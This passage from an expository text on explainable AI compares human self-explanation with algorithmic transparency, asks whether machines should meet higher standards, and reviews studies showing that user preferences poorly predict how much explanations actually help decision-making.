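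These findings don't show that people's explanations are always wrong. Nisbett and Wilson chose an influence that people were unlikely to notice, and Johansson's participants made quick choices that didn't matter much. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report their thoughts fairly reliably while they work on a problem, and less reliably afterwards. A loan officer who goes through a written checklist can probably report accurately which item the applicant failed.

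### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2018 that it is hard to justify demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people. We accept a judge's reasons without asking what happened in the judge's brain, and on this view an AI system that can give the same kind of reasons is transparent enough. A stricter standard could also do harm if it kept an accurate program out of use and left the decisions to people who make more mistakes and explain their decisions no better.

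Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh disagree, arguing that some situations call for higher standards for algorithms than for people. One might think so for several reasons. A biased program may affect every loan applicant in the country, whereas a biased loan officer affects only those at one branch. People also know from experience how other people tend to go wrong, for instance when tired or in a hurry, but a program can fail in ways nobody would think to look for. And a person who gives false reasons can be questioned, disciplined or sued.

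Programs are much easier to test than people. To find out whether American employers discriminated by race without relying on the employers' own explanations, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out thousands of fictitious résumés that differed in whether the name sounded white or black. The résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls. A bank can run the equivalent experiment on its lending program in minutes by changing one entry at a time on real applications.

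So the same principle can apply to people and machines: one shouldn't rely on a decision-maker's own account when there is a way to check it. In practice this means asking more of machines, because they are much easier to check. But the principle supports a higher standard only where a useful check exists. Requiring a bank to describe every calculation in its network would help neither the applicant nor anyone investigating whether the bank discriminates, so the principle doesn't support that demand.

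### What people like and what helps them

Many studies still measure success by asking people what they prefer or trust, as the BDI and model reconciliation experiments partly did.

In *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems* (2020), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that two easier ways to measure whether explanations are meaningful didn't predict how well people made decisions with an AI system's help. One was asking people about their trust and preferences, and the other was having them predict the AI's output.

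*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested designs meant to make people think harder about an AI's advice, such as having them make their own decision before seeing it. In an experiment with 199 people, participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown explanations. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most. A hospital that chose its software by surveying staff would probably reject the versions that best protect patients from the program's mistakes.
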